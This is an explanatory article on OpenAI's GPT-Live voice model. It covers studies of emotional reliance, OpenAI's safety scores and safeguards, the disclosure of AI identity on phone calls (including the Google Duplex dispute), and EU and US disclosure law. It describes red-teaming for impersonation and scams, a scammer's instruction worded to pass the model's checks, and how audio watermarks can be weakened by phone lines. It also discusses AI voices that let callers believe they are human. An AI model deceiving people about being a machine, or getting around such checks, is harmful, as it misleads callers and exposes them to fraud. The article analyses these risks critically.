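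In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after controlling for time spent with the chatbot. The difference in dependence was especially large for the engaging voice. These advantages shrank among the heaviest users, particularly those who used the neutral voice.

However, adjusting for time spent can be misleading, because the voice affected how long people used ChatGPT. People typed for an average of 4.35 minutes a day but talked to the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes, about 40 per cent longer. Six minutes a day was typical for those who talked, but anyone who typed for that long was unusually keen, and keen users tended to be lonelier and more dependent. Comparing people who spent the same time could therefore make the voice look better than it was.

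In a revised version, Fang and colleagues reported that neither the assigned mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) nor the assigned conversation topic had a significant effect. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial can't separate these explanations because the researchers set only a daily minimum for use.

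This trial is the best evidence against the worry about humanlike voices, since it compares an expressive voice with a plainer one and with no voice. But most participants used ChatGPT only briefly. Simon Willison talked to GPT-Live for an hour on one walk, whereas even the heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The trial also used GPT-4o, which couldn't say "mhmm" while someone was confiding in it. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it can't show whether ChatGPT as a whole makes people more or less lonely.

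Two other papers draw less reassuring conclusions from the same trial. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports substantial changes in whom people preferred for emotional support, both among those who had discussed personal subjects and among those who had chosen their own subjects. It argues that routine use can lead people to turn to AI repeatedly because AI, unlike friends, is always available. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) argues that such support can change people's preferences even if they didn't choose it. But text chatbots are just as available as voice ones, so constant availability is a reason to worry about chatbots in general more than about humanlike voices.

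A chatbot's behaviour may matter more than its sound. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared relationship-seeking AI with AI that avoided relationships with its users. For every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking version, about one extra person came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. When the conversations were also emotional, this rose to one extra person in every 11. A developer could change this behaviour without changing the voice's accent or timbre.

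Psychologists also disagree about whether "attachment" is the right word. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that these bonds can be meaningful, but found that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. This is a good reason not to call heavy users addicts, but it is weaker evidence about emotional reliance, since people can depend on a chatbot more than is good for them without being addicted.

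### How GPT-Live scored

Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI tested how it replied when users showed signs of emotional reliance, mental illness or self-harm. One set of prompts came from real conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI created the other set by generating text from its safety policies and turning it into speech.

| | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
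|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, real prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Emotional reliance, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Mental health, real prompts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Mental health, synthetic prompts | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Self-harm, real prompts | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Self-harm, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

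OpenAI doesn't define the scores, but it calls a fall in them a "regression", so a higher score must be safer. A score of 0.82 probably means that OpenAI judged 82 per cent of the replies acceptable. It made both tests difficult on purpose, so that doesn't mean GPT-Live-1 mishandles 18 per cent of such moments in everyday use.

GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on synthetic prompts about emotional reliance, but slightly worse on real ones. OpenAI says the synthetic prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often more ambiguous, have a longer history, and may include repeated attempts to push the model towards an unsafe reply. For example, a synthetic user might announce that they have stopped seeing their friends because ChatGPT is all they need, while a real user might mention, 20 minutes into a chat about work, that it is nice to have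 somebody who listens. OpenAI warns that success on the synthetic test may not carry over to real use, so the results on real prompts deserve more weight.

The fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is a little more worrying because of how OpenAI chose the real prompts. It built that test around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally, and a new model should easily do better on those. But OpenAI compared GPT-Live with the latest version of Advanced Voice Mode, in which it may already have fixed some of the mistakes.

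OpenAI says the fall isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't say how many prompts it used. If it used 100 for each model and every reply either passed or failed, the 95 per cent interval for the change would run from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about four. GPT-Live-1 could therefore be considerably worse than the old voice or no worse at all. If the two sets of results were independent, OpenAI would need about 270 prompts for a fall of six points to count as significant.

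GPT-Live-1 mini improved on its predecessor in mental health and self-harm but still scored below GPT-Live-1. If the scores are shares of acceptable replies, the mini failed on 8 per cent of the real prompts about self-harm and 16 per cent of those about mental health, compared with 4 and 10 per cent for GPT-Live-1. The gaps were only two or three points on synthetic prompts, so the smaller model seems to have more trouble with the ambiguous cases. These scores are for the July models, which OpenAI has since replaced.

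They also grade replies without measuring how those replies affect the people who hear them. A user could get a thousand acceptable replies over six months and still end up relying on ChatGPT instead of friends. OpenAI doesn't say whether its graders listened to the replies or only read them. A sentence that encourages someone to call their sister may be appropriate in writing, but a very tender voice could make that person want to keep talking to ChatGPT.

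### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's live checks can interrupt or end a conversation. For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's support messages for voice and included expert-vetted crisis helplines. It also trained the model to behave appropriately with teenagers and lets parents decide whether their teenager can use Voice. Parents who have linked their account to their child's may get a notification about signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent.

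These measures are well suited to a crisis, when one sentence can show that someone is in danger. Emotional reliance tends to build over weeks of conversations that are each harmless, so there may never be a moment when the software should interrupt. Watermarks don't help either, because these users already know the voice is artificial.

OpenAI's testers identified emotional reliance as a problem early on, and the company made fixing it a priority before the launch. OpenAI says later rounds of testing confirmed that its fixes were robust. But testers who spend an afternoon trying to provoke bad replies can't learn how a year of pleasant conversations affects someone who lives alone.

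OpenAI also promised to measure and monitor emotional reliance over the longer term after the launch, building on the 2025 studies. This suits the problem better than any of its other safeguards. The problem matters to many people. In an Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,000 British adults, reported in the same issue of The Deep View, 31 per cent of those who regularly used chatbots said they did so for emotional support.

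OpenAI, however, has a conflict of interest. It has cited the near-doubling of voice use since July as a sign of success, but in its own trial the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes. Outside researchers would need access to the monitoring data to check how the company weighs growth in use against users' wellbeing.

Tracking heavy users would not show whether ChatGPT made them lonely or they were already lonely when they started using it. OpenAI could get a better answer by randomly assigning volunteers to either the current voice or one that murmurs and laughs less, then following both groups for several months. If those with the livelier voice talked to it for longer and saw less of their friends than the other group, the voice would be the likely cause.

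## When the listener does not know it is a machine

ChatGPT users tap a button to talk to an AI, but someone who answers the phone or plays a voice message forwarded by a friend may have only the sound to judge by, and probably isn't listening for signs of a machine.

A voice that sounds faintly metallic in the ChatGPT app could be more convincing on the phone, because traditional phone audio carries only frequencies below 4,000 hertz. That removes much of the hiss that separates an "s" from an "f", along with some of the fine detail that might make an artificial voice sound wrong. Pauses, interruptions and murmurs come through almost intact, and these are what GPT-Live improved most.

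People who know that the speaker is a machine can decide how much to tell it, whether to check its answers and whether to ask for a person instead. For years, anyone who suspected that a caller was a recording could find out by asking it a question, but GPT-Live would answer the question.

### Phone calls at five cents a minute

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI began selling GPT-Live-1 to developers for $0.05 a minute, with support for phone calls. According to the model's reference page, *GPT-Live 1*, OpenAI bills by the second and charges separately for the background model and any tools. At that price, 1,000 three-minute calls cost $150, before those extras and the phone company's charges.

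The model can answer or make phone calls. For an outgoing call, OpenAI tells developers to supply the number to ring, the number to show as the caller's, and instructions such as "Help the user schedule an appointment." OpenAI must first enable outgoing calls for each organisation. A call can last up to two hours, and the developer's software can transfer it to a person.

Developers also write the instructions that give the voice its identity. OpenAI's sample for an older voice model begins, "You are Alex, a friendly concierge for Example Corp." It doesn't tell Alex to mention being an AI, though a developer could add that in one line. When OpenAI released an earlier voice model to developers in August 2025, it required them to make clear to users that they were talking to an AI, unless the context made this obvious. Such a requirement gives OpenAI grounds to cut off a developer who breaks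 it, but the person on the phone may never realise they were talking to an AI.

Yelp, the American review site, already uses GPT-Live-1 in Yelp Host, which answers restaurants' phones and takes reservations and food orders. When Yelp Host launched, restaurants could choose an AI voice to suit their personality, according to the trade publication Restaurant Dive. Yelp later added eight more voices and the option of a fully customised one, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

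It is unclear whether Yelp makes sure callers know that Yelp Host is an AI. Restaurants can customise its name, greeting and persona, so one caller might hear "this is the AI host" and another only "Hi, this is Mia." It can transfer callers to a person if they ask, but a caller who thinks Mia is a person has less reason to ask.

Alex Levy, Yelp's chief technology officer, said in OpenAI's announcement that with GPT-Live-1, callers were "speaking fuller, more natural sentences". People often speak to phone menus in clipped keywords, so this suggests that callers treat the new voice more like a person. It doesn't show that they believe it is a person, because they may have noticed, as ChatGPT users have, that it understands whole sentences.

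### The dispute over Google Duplex

At its annual developer conference in May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that made phone calls for users of its voice assistant. It played a recording of Duplex booking a haircut. The woman at the salon gave no sign of knowing that she was talking to a machine. When she asked it to wait a moment, it replied "mm-hmm", and the conference audience laughed.

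Critics objected that Google had deceived her, and that the "ums" and "mm-hmms" seemed designed to deceive. Within days, Google said it would build disclosure into the product. In demonstrations that June, Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and said it was recording the call.

One can defend the original call because the salon got a customer, the conversation took about a minute, and hesitations can make speech easier to follow. If Duplex had announced itself, the woman might have hung up, and the customer would have had no appointment. But that risk also supports the critics. If people would hang up on a machine, they care whether they are talking to one, and concealing it stops them from choosing whether to stay on the line.

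Duplex could handle only a few narrow tasks, and Google controlled every call, so Google's change of policy largely settled whether people were told they were talking to a machine. GPT-Live-1 can talk about almost anything, and many companies can give it a name and a phone line, so callers now depend on each company to tell them.

### Safeguards against impersonation

OpenAI gave ChatGPT only preset voices and tried to stop it from imitating real people. It also hired outside testers to work with its own staff on provoking bad behaviour from the models in several languages, a practice called red-teaming. Their tests covered impersonation, identifying people by their voices, scams and manipulation. They turned off the separate software that monitors conversations live, so that it couldn't hide the models' weaknesses.

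OpenAI reported that the models already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation in early testing, before it made fixes in other areas. It didn't say how many times testers tried to get the models to break these policies, or how often they succeeded. The report dates from July, when GPT-Live had only preset voices. Since September, companies have been able to ask OpenAI's sales team for a custom voice. OpenAI says in its announcement that they must be eligible, but not who qualifies or how it checks that the person whose voice they want to use has agreed.

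Preset voices make it hard for the model to pose as someone the listener knows, such as a daughter or a boss, but they don't prevent it from posing as a stranger. Few people know anyone in their bank's fraud department, so a scammer posing as an employee there needs only a voice that sounds calm and human.

OpenAI's other checks may catch some of these calls. On difficult prompts about illicit behaviour taken from real conversations, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safe replies, compared with 0.74 for Advanced Voice Mode. However, a scammer's instructions needn't sound illegal. "You work for the bank's security team, and you need to confirm the customer's details" could come from a criminal or a bank. OpenAI would be more likely to tell them apart by looking at the whole account, where it might find that a customer claiming to run a hair salon was ringing hundreds of pensioners a day. It says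 it uses the same monitoring and enforcement systems for GPT-Live as for its text models.

### How a watermark works, and why it doesn't help during a call

Since 31 July, OpenAI has put SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in what it calls "supported" audio from ChatGPT Voice and its API. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses watermarks as well as metadata, the information attached to a file about its origin. Metadata can hold more detail, but it can disappear when someone uploads the file or converts it to another format, while a watermark is part of the sound itself.

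OpenAI doesn't explain how software finds the mark in speech. A textbook method, simpler than SynthID, shows how software can detect a signal too faint to hear. Digital audio consists of many measurements of the sound wave, called samples. A secret key assigns each sample a plus or a minus, and the generator raises or lowers the sample accordingly, by 1 per cent of the speech's typical size. To look for the mark, the detector reverses the sign of every sample the key assigned a minus, then adds up all the samples.

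In unmarked audio, the pluses and minuses are unrelated to the sound, so they mostly cancel out, leaving a random remainder that typically grows with the square root of the number of samples, *N*. In marked audio, the nudges now all point the same way, so their total grows with *N* itself. Marked audio is therefore expected to score 0.01 × √*N* standard deviations above zero. Ten seconds at 24,000 samples a second is 240,000 samples, which gives 4.9 standard deviations. Unmarked audio would score that high by chance about once in two million clips.

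A traditional phone line carries only 8,000 samples a second, so the same ten seconds would contain 80,000. The expected score would fall to 2.8 standard deviations, and about one unmarked clip in 400 would score that high by chance. That many false alarms would make a public checker of little use. Thirty seconds of phone audio would restore the original score, so a voicemail might be long enough to check even when a single sentence isn't.

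Real phone calls degrade audio more than this. Mobile networks compress speech by discarding details that listeners are unlikely to miss, and an inaudible watermark is such a detail. If someone records the call by holding a second phone to the speaker, the room adds noise and echo. When Google first put SynthID in AI-generated music in 2023, it said that the watermark survived added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed. That is encouraging, but phone calls process sound differently, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include test results for them or specify whether live phone audio is among the "supported" kinds.

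Even a watermark that survived perfectly wouldn't warn anyone during a call, because people can't hear it and OpenAI's public checker works only on a finished file. A woman who suspected that a caller claiming to be from her bank was a machine would have to record the call and upload it, and by then she might have given away her password. OpenAI lets other companies build the checker into their own products, so a phone company could in principle screen calls automatically, but it would have to analyse private conversations, and many customers might object.

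The checker also looks only for signals from OpenAI's tools. A scammer could use another company's voice, or a downloadable model such as Nvidia's PersonaPlex, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that the speaker was human. OpenAI doesn't even treat it as proof that the recording was made without its tools. A detected watermark is more informative and could help the police or a journalist afterwards, but it shows only where the sound came from. A genuine call from Yelp Host and a fraudulent one could both contain it.

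### The European rules

Disclosure laws deal with the problem more directly, by requiring someone to tell the listener. The European Union's rule is the strictest considered here. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide conversational AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call for a spoken statement at the start of a phone call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant." A distinctive tone isn't enough by itself, nor is a watermark or the word "assistant", which could describe a person. The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. An AI that makes bookings must also say whom it is acting for. The call that Google played in 2018 would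 not meet these requirements.

A company doesn't have to give notice if it is obvious that the speaker is an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases in which an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. It counts a robotic voice as evidence that the AI is obvious and a human-sounding one as evidence against. So the more human GPT-Live sounds, the harder it becomes for a company to rely on the exception. A service open to the general public can't rely on the exception if its likely users include children, elderly people or others who might not recognise an AI.

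The law also exempts some systems that authorities use to investigate crime, but not hotlines where the public can report it. Another exemption covers systems that exist only for research, and the Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human. GPT-Live is a commercial product, so it is less clear that researchers testing it could tell it to pretend to be human.

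The duty to disclose falls on the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. If a company like Yelp sold an AI phone host in Europe, it would have to make sure callers received the AI notice whichever restaurant was using the host. It could let restaurants choose the host's voice and name, but it couldn't safely let them delete the notice.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark artificial audio in a form that software can detect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with this requirement, a deadline that has now passed. The Commission exempts live, unrecorded audio only if marking it isn't technically feasible and the listener knows it is artificial.

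Businesses that publish a deepfake recording also have to disclose that it is artificial. The Commission applies the term even to realistic people who don't exist but plausibly could, so an advertisement with an invented customer's voice could need a label. Someone who makes a fake voice message for purely personal reasons doesn't have to label it, but the company that provided the software still has to mark the audio.

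Companies that break these rules risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

### The American rules

American federal law on automated calls mainly requires that people agree to receive them. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the FCC, which regulates telephone services, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under this law. A company that uses GPT-Live-1 to call somebody's mobile phone therefore needs their consent first, except in an emergency or under a specific exemption. The consent must be in writing if the call contains advertising.

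According to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*, the message also has to identify who is responsible for the call. That is different from disclosing that the voice is artificial. "This is Mia from Northern Dental" identifies the business, but a patient could still think Mia is a human receptionist.

Federal trial courts also don't have to follow the FCC's ruling. The Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that they can interpret the 1991 law themselves, so a judge could find that the law doesn't cover a conversational AI.

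Later in 2024, the FCC (2024) proposed further rules on AI in robocalls, including a requirement to disclose the AI during the call. EPIC, an American privacy group, supported special protection against interactive AI and cloned voices. But it acknowledged that many AI calls only remind people of an appointment or read out a security code, and that the recipients don't care whether they hear a recording of a person or a computer's voice. This is a good reason to treat reminders differently from conversations, in which people may give away information or change their minds.

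The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) lists a bill that would require robocalls to disclose when an AI is imitating a human, which suggests that there was still no general federal duty to disclose AI in calls as of May. In September, a draft FCC order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), restated the need for consent but dealt mostly with how people can withdraw it.

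California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under the law. The law defines "online" in terms of websites and apps, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary phone call. It also requires an intention to deceive, which would be hard to prove against a restaurant that had only given its AI a name.

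Two newer Californian laws fill only some of the gaps. Since 2025, callers who use automatic diallers to play a prerecorded message have had to tell people if the voice is AI-generated, but a live conversation with GPT-Live isn't obviously "prerecorded". Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots have had to give notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, but that law excludes bots used only for customer service.

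### The same call in three places

Suppose a man calls a restaurant to book a table, and a voice running on GPT-Live-1 answers, "Rosa's, this is Mia, the assistant. How can I help?" Mia books the table, and he says he looks forward to meeting her.

If the restaurant is in Lyon, Mia should have said in her greeting that she was an AI. His last remark shows he has misunderstood, so the system should correct him then too, even though he hasn't asked. The company that supplied Mia would be responsible, not Rosa's, unless Rosa's had developed the system itself or had it developed under the restaurant's name.

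In Chicago, the same greeting would probably comply with federal law. The consent rules don't apply because he called the restaurant. In San Francisco, California's bot law probably wouldn't help him with a phone call either. In both cities, he might not find out that Mia was a machine until he arrived and asked for her.

Now suppose Mia rings his mobile on Saturday to confirm the booking. In Lyon, she has to say again that she is an AI. In the two American cities, the restaurant needs his consent to the call, which he may have given when he booked. If Mia also wants to tell him about a wine offer, the restaurant needs his written consent. It wouldn't need his consent if she rang his office landline only to confirm the booking. Federal law still doesn't clearly require her to say that she is an AI.

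The Saturday call could also come from a fraudster who has copied Mia's greeting and wants a card number to "hold the table". That would be illegal in all three places, but the threat of a fine may not deter the caller. The Congressional Research Service reports that a large share of illegal robocalls to Americans, perhaps most, come from abroad, and that in 2023 the government collected none of the robocall fines it imposed that year. The man could protect himself by hanging up and ringing the restaurant on its published number, whether the fraudster's voice was human or artificial.
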